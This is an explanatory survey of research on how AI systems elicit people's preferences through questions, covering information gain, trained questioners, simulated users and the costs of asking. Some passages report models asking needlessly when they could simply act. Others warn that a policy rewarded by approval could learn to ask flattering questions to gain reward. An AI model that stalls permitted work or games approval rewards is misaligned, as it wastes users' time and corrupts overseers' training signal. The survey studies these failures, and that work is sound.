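Suppose the owner tells her robot to clear the table gently, and the system considers four profiles equally likely. She may mainly want nothing to break, the table to stay unscratched, the toddler to stay asleep, or the robot to move slowly near people. The entropy over these profiles is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

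The system could ask whether she mainly wants to avoid damage. Either answer leaves two equally likely profiles, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1, so the question yields 1 bit of information.

It could instead ask whether she is mainly worried about noise. A yes, which has a probability of 1/4, identifies her profile, while a no leaves three profiles, with an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so this question yields 0.81 bits of information.

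People also misread questions or answer carelessly. If 10% of answers are wrong, a yes to the question about damage leaves the two damage profiles with a probability of 45% each and the other two with 5% each. That distribution has an entropy of 1.47 bits, so the question now yields only 0.53 bits.

| How the question splits the four profiles | All answers correct | 10% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
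| Two and two | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| One and three | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |

A clear question can therefore yield more information than a confusing one that divides the profiles more evenly. In this example, if more than about 3% of the answers to the even question are wrong, it yields less information than the uneven question does without errors.

Splitting the profiles evenly matters more when there are many of them. With 64 equally likely profiles and no wrong answers, six questions that each halve the remaining profiles always find the right one, while asking about one profile at a time takes about 32 questions on average.

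Entropy also shows when questions are worth asking. Participants' verdicts on GATE's test cases had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77-to-23 split. If everyone had agreed, GPT-4 could have learned the common answers once, without needing to question each person.

The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to compute:

EIG(q) = H(y) − average of H(y | θ)

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's profile. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a game in which the system has to guess a famous person. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, while asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. The system can hardly predict the answer to the metal question, but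 it couldn't do so even if it knew the person was Barack Obama or Elvis Presley, so the answer wouldn't help to tell them apart. A system that asked about whatever it was least sure of could waste many turns on such questions.

Two weaknesses remain even when the calculation is exact. If the owner is worried about her grandmother's teapot and no profile mentions it, a yes-or-no question about the listed profiles won't reveal this. The formula also treats all uncertainty about θ as equally important, so it may favour a question about scratches even if the table is steel and the answer wouldn't change what the robot does.

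### Combining the calculation with a language model

The formula needs a list of possible preferences and a probability for every answer. A language model can supply both, while ordinary code does the arithmetic. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a system, OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), for recommending news articles.

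In OPEN, GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN represents a reader as ten weights, one per feature. It starts with many random sets of weights, called personas, in which the weights vary more for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.

Each question offers two options with two features each. Ten features make 45 possible options and 990 pairs, few enough for the program to calculate the expected information gain of every pair. GPT-4 turns the pair with the highest gain into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.

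OPEN then gives more weight to the personas that make the reader's choice more likely. Suppose the reader picks science and politics over sport and celebrities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this choice has a probability of 88% for a persona that scores the first option 2 points higher, and 27% for one that scores it 1 point lower. If the two personas had equal weight before, their weights are now 77% and 23%. OPEN fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas, draws new personas from it and picks the next question.

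Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each of six set-ups. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The researchers measured how much and how quickly the questions improved predictions of these choices.

The full OPEN system predicted people's choices best. Its weights made better predictions from answers to OPEN's questions than from answers to pairwise questions that GPT-4 picked without the calculation. The weights also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript, given the same answers to OPEN's questions. OPEN's advantage therefore comes partly from asking better questions and partly from keeping better track of the answers.

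The language model was still essential. When participants had to interpret the lists of features themselves, without GPT-4's wording, results were significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open questions also worked far better than either kind of pairwise question, although not as well as the full system. OPEN can't use open answers because its update needs a choice between two options. The study covered only one subject area, and the ten features stayed fixed.

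Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the features by importance, and these rankings predicted choices less well than OPEN's weights. A ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. Someone who ranks science above politics and sport might still prefer an article that combines politics and sport to one about science. They would if their weights for the three topics were 3, 2 and 2, since the combined article would score 4 and the science article 3, but not if the weight for science were 5.

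People were also poor judges of how well the questions worked. Participants thought the pairwise questions GPT-4 wrote had covered their preferences well, but rated them much lower after seeing the test articles. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' study, participants similarly preferred corrected summaries even where the corrections hadn't improved predictions.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) applies the calculation to online shopping. A customer wants one of ten similar products, such as phone cases, and the system may ask only yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 proposes eight questions and judges which answers would fit each product description. The system then picks the question with the lowest expected entropy after the answer, and so the highest expected information gain.

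Ten equally likely products have an entropy of 3.32 bits. A question that splits them evenly yields 1 bit of information, while one that singles out a single product yields 0.47. In 150 shopping tasks, the system did better after three questions than two ordinary ways of prompting GPT-4 did after four. By the fourth question there was little left to learn. The method needs more computation because GPT-4 has to assess eight questions against ten products at every turn. Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept the extra computation so that they can ask people fewer questions.

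GPT-4 also played the customers, using the description of the chosen product. This matters because GPT-4 scores whether an answer fits a product as either 0 or 1. A single wrong answer can give the right product a probability of zero, which no later answer can raise. If 10% of a real customer's answers were wrong in this way, the right product would still be a candidate after three questions only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Scores such as 0.9 and 0.1 would let the system recover from a wrong answer.

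A language model can also lose track of earlier answers. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o regularly suggested possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew longer. Their system checks each possibility against every previous answer, drops those that conflict and treats the rest as equally likely. In games of Twenty Questions, it raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average compared with simply prompting the model to ask questions. This result and OPEN's better predictions from the same answers are good reasons to keep a separate record of a person's preferences, rather than rely on the language model to infer them from the conversation.

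### Training a model to ask

Calculating the value of many possible questions at every turn is slow. The alternative is to train the language model to ask good questions by itself, but ordinary chatbot training may discourage this. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect the cause is that annotators compare replies after seeing only the conversation so far. A confident guess can then look more helpful than a question whose benefit comes a turn later. Zhang, Knox and Choi instead simulate the following turns before deciding which reply is better.

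*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) uses three language models and rewards questions by their effect on the final answer. The Questioner, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, receives a request and may ask about the user. The Roleplayer, the larger Mixtral, answers as a user with a written persona. The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the persona and writes an ideal answer to the request, called the gold response. The Questioner has no access to the persona or the gold response.

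Suppose the request is for a pasta recipe and the persona is a vegetarian, so the gold response is a vegetarian recipe. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten conversations about the request, each with up to three questions.
2. The original, untrained Questioner reads each conversation, and the program calculates how likely it would be to write the gold response.
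3. The program keeps the conversation with the highest probability, which will probably be one in which the Questioner asked about diet.
4. The current Questioner writes its own answer after the selected conversation.
5. The original model trains on the questions and answers selected in this way for all requests and personas, and the process repeats with the new model.

The score for a conversation s and a gold response g is log p(g | request, s). Subtracting log p(g | request), which doesn't depend on the questions, gives the information that the conversation provided about the gold response. This score addresses the problem with the steel table. A question about the user's favourite colour may reveal a lot about the persona, but it doesn't raise the score if the gold recipe is no more likely than before.

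Andukuri and colleagues created 25,500 combinations of request, persona and gold response, and tested the Questioner on requests and personas it hadn't seen in training. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's in 72% of comparisons. The improvement also held when other language models played the user.

Step 4 was necessary. The model became worse at answering when the researchers trained it on questions alone. When they trained it on the gold responses instead of its own answers, it began to make things up, probably because GPT-4 had read the whole persona, so the gold responses contained details that never came up in the conversation.

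A control experiment suggests that part of the benefit didn't depend on learning about the particular person. Andukuri and colleagues had the Roleplayer answer as a randomly chosen other persona. The gold responses still became more likely from round to round, although they remained much less likely than with the right persona. The researchers point out that different personas can share interests, such as music and cooking, so even the wrong person's answers can help.

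*TO-GATE* (2025) extends this approach by also training the model to avoid ineffective questions and adding a separate component that summarises the answers.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues work backwards from a finished description of a user. They start with film profiles that a language model wrote from people's ratings, which typically list favourite genres, themes and directors. Gemini 2.0, a large Google model, sorts the facts from general to specific and writes a question for each. The program then deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. In one example, it first removes a limited interest in animated musicals, then the favourite directors, and finally the genres.

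Each deletion provides a training example. A smaller model, Gemma, receives the profile without the deleted fact and learns to generate the question that would elicit it. In use, Gemma starts from an empty profile, so its questions cover genres first and details such as special effects later.

Montazeralghaem and colleagues let the trained model ask ten questions to reconstruct a hidden profile, then scored the reconstruction by how closely its wording matched the original. With training, two measures of overlap improved: ROUGE rose from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The simulated user in this comparison had trained on the same generated questions, which may have made the trained model's questions easier for it to answer. Training also helped when an ordinary Gemini model played the user, so the shared training questions can't explain the whole gain.

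However, reconstructing a profile is a less useful goal than STaR-GATE's, because it weights a fact by how much it affects the profile's wording, whether or not the fact would change a recommendation. Asking general questions before specific ones is also only a rule of thumb. If nearly everyone who uses a horror film website likes horror, asking about genre first wastes a turn.

Newer systems reward individual questions. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) uses the reduction in entropy after each answer as the reward, in conversations about what kind of chart a user wants. But the reduction depends partly on which answer the user happens to give. In the example of the four profiles, the question about noise removes 2 bits if the answer is yes, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.42 bits otherwise. The question about damage always removes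 1 bit. When the answer is yes, the question about noise therefore earns twice the reward of the question about damage, although it removes less entropy on average.

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore compares training on the actual gain with training on the expected gain, which averages over the possible answers. Training on the expected gain worked better in guessing games about animals, plants and countries, but not about celebrities. After training on such games, a model also asked better questions of a patient simulated by GPT-5. The accuracy of its resulting answers rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. With about 90 cases in each group, both differences could be due to chance. This test also involved diagnosing illnesses rather than finding out what a person wants.

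Rewarding each question separately can also make a system short-sighted. Asking the robot's owner who lives with her may not clarify what she means by "gently", but it can lead to a useful question about when the toddler sleeps. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards a question both for what it reveals immediately and for the average result of several conversations that continue from it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one questioner with simulated users who answer a set number of questions and another with simulated users who may run out of time without warning. The hypothesis is that the second questioner will learn to ask its most valuable questions first.

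### Real people and simulated users

The evidence for trained questioners comes almost entirely from simulations, as the table shows.

| Study | Who answered the questions | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (GATE) | 388 people | Predictions of people's judgements on new cases |
| Handa and colleagues (OPEN) | About 40 people in each set-up | Predictions of choices between news articles |
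| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | GPT-4 | Finding one product among ten |
| Andukuri and colleagues (STaR-GATE) | Language models playing personas | Wins against the original model's answers |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | Gemma or Gemini with a film profile | Overlap with the hidden profile |

Simulated users are useful for training because they can answer hundreds of thousands of questions. One round of STaR-GATE needs 125,000 conversations, which would be very expensive with real people. Researchers can also compare a system's conclusion about a simulated user with a known profile, whereas nobody has a complete list of a real person's preferences.

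A simulated user's preferences are set in its prompt, so there is no reason for it to state a rule about email addresses and then break it. In the film experiments, it answers "no preference" when the profile doesn't mention a subject, while a real viewer might form an opinion on the spot. *TO-GATE* lists its use of GPT-4 to simulate conversations as a limitation, and says that real elicitation could be "slightly different". The difference may be more than slight for people who are unsure what they want.

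Li and colleagues tested how well such simulations work by giving GPT-4 descriptions of invented people and having it answer in their place. GPT-4 simulated people well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on questions about when it is ethical to steal bread. A questioner that does well with simulated users may therefore be ready for use on a shopping website but not for asking people about their values.

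### A dialogue that produces a personal reward model

The methods so far mostly assume that a person already has preferences for the system to discover. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on psychological research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences when they meet an unfamiliar case. The paper's system helps a person work out what they think, then uses the conversation to build a reward model for that person alone.

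In their first study, participants decided what it means for a machine to behave respectfully. They watched a blue character on a small grid with three other characters, each with its own orchard. The blue character could pick apples, including other characters' apples, or collect rubbish. The dialogue had four stages:

1. The program groups recorded attempts by similarity and shows the participant a typical one from each group. The participant says whether the blue character was respectful and why.
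2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the participant relied on and suggests others to consider. The participant explains which of them matter. Anyone who changes their mind can go back over the examples.
3. The model estimates the probability that the participant would call each of a second set of attempts respectful. The program picks the one where the model is least certain, and the participant judges and explains it.
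4. GPT-3.5 then acts as the reward model. It reads the whole conversation and a text version of a new attempt, and gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more likely verdict and 0 otherwise.

The uncertainty in stage 3 is

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. This measure is easier to compute than expected information gain, but it doesn't show whether the model is unsure because it knows too little about the participant or because the attempt is a borderline case that the participant would also find hard to judge. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this weakness with thrash metal. However, a participant's explanation may still be informative when the verdict isn't.

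Twenty-one people took part in the study of respect, and nine others in a second study about whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident. The dialogues averaged 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. Participants then judged 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 that they hadn't used for training.

The researchers mainly compared their method with a version of Kwon and colleagues' method, in which the language model sees labelled and explained examples but has no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on 30 labels per person, either separately for each participant or on everyone's labels together. The scores for respect are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful attempts. Guessing gives 50% in both studies.

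| Reward model | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

Reflection improved the language model's accuracy by 9 points for respect and 12 for the dilemmas. The evidence for the dilemmas is weak, with nine participants and a confidence interval from 4 to 27 points. The neural networks did much better than the dialogue on the dilemmas, although they needed 30 labels per person while the dialogue used six examples. The dialogue, using four examples, did better than the neural networks for respect.

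Blair and colleagues attribute the difference to how much participants agreed. They identified 12 features that participants used to judge respect. One participant cared only about whether characters stayed in their own part of the grid, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair used the same set. Pooling such labels gives a network contradictory examples. Participants agreed more about the accidents, where eight of the nine considered the number of casualties and whether people had obeyed traffic rules. A long personal dialogue therefore seems most useful when people disagree and labels are scarce.

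The system is supposed to produce a rule that can score any behaviour the blue character might learn, but Blair and colleagues evaluated their reward models by having them predict answers to a test. The 20 test scenarios came from a fixed set, so they can't show how the rule would score new behaviour that a policy finds in training. Blair and colleagues didn't report training a policy. They note that querying a language model throughout training could be prohibitively expensive, and suggest having it write reward code instead.

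The dialogue also changes what counts as a correct prediction, because participants may revise their judgements. Li and colleagues checked whether people's judgements shifted in GATE, which would have been a warning sign, whereas Blair and colleagues want participants to reconsider. Several of their participants described how their idea of respect had become more detailed, and some adopted features that GPT-3.5 had suggested. Seven of the 21 went back over the examples after seeing its suggestions.

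This makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Participants judged the test scenarios after the dialogue, so the reward model was given the conversation that helped to form their views. Suppose GPT-3.5 suggests that collecting rubbish is respectful, and a participant agrees and uses this criterion in the test. The reward model will predict those judgements well, whether the suggestion brought out something the participant already valued or just gave them a convenient answer. Asking the same people to judge new scenarios a week later would help to distinguish the two cases, because people should hold on to their existing values for longer than to an answer they accepted for convenience.

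## When to ask, and how people respond

Answering questions takes time, so a system has to decide whether a question is worth asking. It also has to account for how its questions affect the person, who may form new preferences while answering or check the result less carefully afterwards.

### What an answer is worth

Expected information gain measures how much a question would tell the system about a person. The *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to papers from 1956 and 1966, measures how much the answer would improve the system's decision:

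value of a question = average result of the best action after each answer − result of the best action without asking

The system should ask if this value exceeds the cost to the person, such as the interruption.

An informative question can have no value. Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot is equally likely to worry about broken glass or about noise. The robot can carry things one at a time, which scores 0.9 if she worries about glass and 0.7 if she worries about noise, or sweep them into a tub, which scores 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Her answer would give the robot one bit of information, the most that a question with two answers can give. But the robot should carry things one at a time whatever she says, so the average score is 0.8 with or without her answer, and asking only wastes her time.

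Now suppose the robot finds a chipped mug. There is a 90% chance that she wants it thrown away and a 10% chance that she treasures it.

| Action | She wants it gone (90%) | She treasures it (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | 1 | −5 | 0.40 |
| Keep it | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

This question yields only 0.47 bits, but its value is 1.00 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the robot should ask unless the harm to her from being interrupted is greater than that.

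Acting first may be better than asking if the user can easily correct a mistake, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out. Suppose a robot is 90% sure which shelf a mug belongs on, and the penalty is 0.05 for asking the user and 0.2 for making her correct a mistake. Acting first has an average penalty of only 0.02, because she has to correct the robot a tenth of the time.

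In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that weighs the expected benefit of asking a question against the effort of answering it. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best methods with hand-tuned thresholds for when to ask.

### Asking when the answer doesn't matter

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether language models recognise when an unclear preference matters. Their rule is that the model should act if a single action is acceptable under every reading of the request. If each reading allows some action but no single action suits them all, the model should ask. If nothing can satisfy the stated requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

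In one group of tasks, four residents rank four apartments, and the best apartment is the one whose worst ranking from any resident is highest. Apartment 1 is nobody's last choice, while each of the others is last for someone. In the first task, the prompt leaves out whether one resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should choose it. In the second task, the missing comparison is between apartments 1 and 2, the two at the bottom of the same resident's list. Whichever she puts last loses to the other, so the model has to ask her.

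The residents' preferences also conflict, and some tasks don't specify how to combine them. If the rule could be either the best total ranking or the most first places, the model can act, because both select apartment 4. If it could also be the lowest-place rule, which selects apartment 1, the model has to ask which rule applies. It is not allowed to choose apartment 4 just because two of the three rules select it. If no apartment meets the limits on rent and commuting time, no answer about preferences will help, so the model should suggest raising a limit.

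Half of the 4,320 tasks called for action, and the other half called for a question or a changed requirement. The percentages below are based on the paper's error counts.

| Model | Didn't act when it should have | Didn't ask or propose the right kind of change when needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 5.5% |

All three models intervened unnecessarily more often than they failed to intervene when needed. The models did worse when preferences conflicted than when preferences were missing, especially Claude Sonnet 5, which made the right decision in 90% of tasks with a missing comparison but 76% of tasks with an unclear rule for combining preferences.

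A change to the prompt removed many of these errors. On half of the tasks, Li, Lin and colleagues specified what an answer had to contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 85.7% to 94.2%. Listing the best action for each possible answer is a direct way to find out whether a question matters, so a designer could require it before the system asks anything.

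The rule requires the robot to ask more often than a value-of-information calculation would, because it ignores both probabilities and the inconvenience of asking. Even if there were only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the owner preferred a slightly different shelf, the robot would have to ask. Some of the questions this benchmark requires would therefore be a nuisance in practice.

In these tasks, the model is told which information is missing. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, studied the harder case where the model has to work out what is missing. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling rides for two vehicles. An "operator" knows facts that are missing from the request and the records, for example that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. A solver calculates whether knowing each fact could improve the plan. Some of the facts that matter are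 paired with a similar one that sounds just as important but can't improve the plan, such as a return time for vehicle 2 that the best plan already meets.

A fact can affect the outcome without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. A new price for maltose changes the best recipe, so only the question about maltose is worth asking.

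Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered, only slightly more than the 32% to 41% of useless twins they uncovered. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, which makes the test harder than a conversation with someone who would respond to "Is there anything else I should know?" Still, the two studies together indicate that models tend to ask about a gap they can see even when it is harmless, and often fail to look for one that would ruin the plan.

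### The cost of guessing for the majority

A question can have little value on average but matter a great deal to a few people. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse this problem with a simple mathematical model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences, for example about an email or a holiday. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Someone in the first group starts with "no" for every preference and someone in the second with "yes", and each preference then flips with probability p. The system knows these proportions but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's benefit is

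U = n − k − B

Each question therefore costs as much as one wrong guess.

If the groups are equally large, one question can be very useful. With ten preferences and p = 0.1, a system that guesses without asking gets half of them wrong, for an average benefit of 5. If it asks one question and assumes the user's other preferences match the answer, it gets each of the other nine right 82% of the time, and the average benefit rises to 7.4. A second question lowers the benefit to 6.6 because the first answer already gave the system most of the information it can use. If p is close to 0.5, the answers are almost no help in predicting the other preferences, and it is best not to ask.

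The result changes if 90% of users are in one group. The table shows the model's results for this case, again with ten preferences and p = 0.1. After two questions, the system assumes that a user is in the minority only if both answers fit that group.

| Number of questions | Benefit to majority users | Benefit to minority users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

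A system that maximises the average asks no questions and serves one user in ten very badly. Asking the two questions would help those users a lot, but the other nine in ten would each lose almost two points by answering questions they didn't need.

Park and colleagues describe this choice with a number γ, which expresses how much the designer dislikes inequality. The system maximises the average of

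U^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary average. With γ = 2, each person's term becomes −1/U, so raising someone's benefit from 1 to 2 counts 45 times as much as raising it from 9 to 10.

In the model, as dislike of inequality increases, the best number of questions can rise at first, but it eventually falls to zero. The worst-off users are those for whom every guess is wrong, and they get no benefit however many questions they answer. Each extra question leaves fewer guesses, which makes it more likely that all of them are wrong. Asking about all ten preferences would give everyone the same benefit of zero.

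This fall depends on the high penalty for asking questions. Park and colleagues also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and set the penalty for each question at 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. The system had to work out which two kinds each person liked best. Asking about four kinds gave the highest average benefit, but the best number rose to nine with γ = 5 and to all ten with γ = 10. Designers therefore have reason to check who benefits from a question before removing it for being unhelpful on average.

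The model assumes two clearly separated groups and the same burden of answering for everyone. It also assumes that all users know what they want and report it correctly.

### People who don't yet have a preference

People often can't answer a question about a feature they don't understand. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking her how deep a tread she wants won't help until someone explains that the depth affects which ground she can walk on safely.

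Three categories borrowed from economics describe what people need before they can state a preference about a feature. They can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an *experience feature*, they need to see examples first. For a *credence feature*, such as fabric when both options are unfamiliar, they need an explanation. The same feature can belong to different categories for different people.

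Saracay and colleagues checked these categories with 25 real people, who imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation.

The benchmark results come from simulated users. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, played 100 customers each for clothes, films and books. Each customer had a target item taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knew only a few of their own preferences about it. The system being tested could talk to the customer for up to five turns, then searched the catalogue and recommended five items. The customer picked one, using only the preferences they had formed by then.

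No model recovered more than 54% of the customer's preferences on average. That was gpt-4.1-mini on clothes; it recovered 40% for films and 38% for books. The customer picked the target item at most 56% of the time, with gpt-5.2 on clothes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target item 94% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but the customer picked it only 28% of the time after a conversation, so poor searching wasn't the main problem.

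The models mostly asked questions and showed examples. None of them explained technical features unprompted, although their instructions included a summary of the three categories. Their descriptions of the items they showed often repeated what the customer had already asked for. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue raised gpt-4.1-mini's average share of recovered preferences from 44% to 61%.

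About 20% of gpt-5.2's questions asked customers to confirm something they had already said. One customer wanted a film with a strong female lead and only mild action, and gpt-5.2 spent several turns asking how strict each requirement was. Such questions could help a real customer if no film met every requirement. In the benchmark, the target film always meets them all, so the questions did little to help find it.

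The simulated customers may need more help than real ones. Only six of the 37 features that mattered to the average clothes shopper were search features, so direct questions could reveal at most about a sixth of the preferences. Saracay and colleagues inferred the categories from purchase histories, with some odd results. For example, no simulated shopper could say whether they wanted a detachable hood without seeing an example, and no simulated reader could have a favourite author without an explanation. The 54% is also approximate, because gpt-oss-120b was used to identify which features each question referred to and was right 74% of the time. The models were also older than those in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. The study of real shoppers is better evidence that people lack some preferences, while the benchmark shows how a system that relies on questions fails when people lack them.

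### Less checking after questions

Real people are also less cooperative than most simulated users. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the system proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of the replies from an ordinary simulated user.

People may not notice the mistake, and being asked questions can make them even less likely to notice it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran an experiment with 180 people who each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions before it answered, and answered the other half straight away.

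Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. With a smart lock, for instance, the installation had to happen within a week, and the participant might prefer to do it without help. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts and followed the participant's answers. It gave each participant three recommendations, of which one was correct and the other two each broke one requirement. A faulty recommendation for the lock might let the participant install it without help, as requested, but include a bracket that took two weeks to arrive.

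Participants who had answered questions felt better understood than those who hadn't (5.4 compared with 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied (5.3 compared with 4.9). They spent less time reading each recommendation (55 seconds compared with 81) and accepted more recommendations unchanged (60% compared with 46%), including more of the faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups.

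Part of the higher acceptance was justified because the recommendations fitted people's tastes better. People requested changes based on taste for 11% of all recommendations, down from 19%. The better fit could also explain some of the increase in accepted faulty recommendations, since people had fewer other reasons to object. Participants pointed out the mistake in 30% of faulty recommendations, down from 38%, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

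The clearest evidence of reduced checking is that participants missed more of the mistakes in parts the assistant had asked about. They pointed out only 23% of these, compared with 37% of the mistakes in other parts, and that 37% was almost the same as when the assistant asked no questions. They also accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part they had discussed, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere.

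Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. In conversation, people use questions and answers to establish that they understand each other well enough to move on, so a topic may feel settled once they have discussed it. People may also look less closely at a recommendation that visibly follows their wishes. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the assistant always used the answers it received. Participants also didn't have to live with the chosen apartment or lock, and they might have checked more carefully if they had.

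### Using the answers to train a reward

A developer might train a reward model on whether people accept an assistant's recommendations. In the experiment, acceptance rose from 46% to 60% when the assistant asked questions, although its recommendations broke just as many requirements as before. The table shows what the developer could infer from an acceptance if half of all recommendations were faulty. The last column is calculated from the experiment's acceptance rates.

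| Condition | Correct ones accepted | Faulty ones accepted | Share of accepted ones that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 61% |
| Questions, mistake in a part not discussed | 76% | 43% | 64% |
| Questions, mistake in a part discussed | 76% | 60% | 56% |

Approval after a friendly interview is therefore weaker evidence on the topics the interview covered, although a developer might expect it to be strongest there. If approval is the reward, a policy could also get more reward by asking a pleasant question before every answer, whether or not it needs the information. None of these studies trained a policy with approval as the reward, so this risk still needs to be tested.

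If people compared two recommendations after the same interview, a general rise in approval would affect both equally and cancel out. But they would still pay less attention to a topic they had discussed, so the developer needs a separate check of the fixed requirements, by a program or by someone who took no part in the interview. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer that they have asked about.

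Another problem is that people may form their preferences while being questioned. Suppose an assistant tells the hiker that deep treads grip well in mud, and she asks for deep treads. If it had added that they wear down quickly on roads, she might have asked for shallow ones. Either answer would enter the training data as her preference, even though what the assistant said helped produce it. GATE's check for shifted preferences could miss this effect.

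The benchmark by Saracay and colleagues can't detect such steering either. The target item fixes each simulated customer's preferences, so an explanation can reveal them but not change them. In their study of real shoppers, they recorded whether people stated a preference after getting help, not whether they kept that preference or liked the sweater.

Saracay and colleagues nevertheless argue that assistants should help people form preferences. The hiker has no earlier preference about treads for the assistant to preserve. If it avoids the subject to keep its measurement neutral, she may buy boots that slip. A reward model trained on her uninformed answers would learn to ignore treads, which isn't what she would want if she understood them.

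This is a good reason to explain, but her answer then shows what she prefers after that particular explanation. A developer should store the explanation with the answer and make sure it covers the drawbacks of each option, as the questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did. If she still wants deep treads after a different but equally accurate explanation, or after a month of walking in them, her answer is better evidence for training the reward model.

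## When the reward model learns the language model's errors

Suppose the hiker has asked for deep treads and a low price but hasn't mentioned weight. A language model comparing boots for her may still have to choose between a light pair and a heavy one, and it may pick the light pair because most boot reviews in its training text praise lightness. If a developer trains a reward model on this choice, the language model's assumption becomes a label that looks just like one from the hiker. A policy trained on that reward model will favour light boots, even if she needs a sturdy pair for carrying a heavy pack.

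In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model replaces the human annotators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that the policy then learns the judge's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

### How a judge model fills the gaps

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators to judges in court, who have to decide cases that the law doesn't settle. In their example, a person who feels tired and has trouble concentrating asks a chatbot for help. The answer should be accurate, refer the person to experts and reduce anxiety, but no answer does all three equally well. An annotator who cares most about reducing anxiety will pick a different answer from one who cares most about accuracy.

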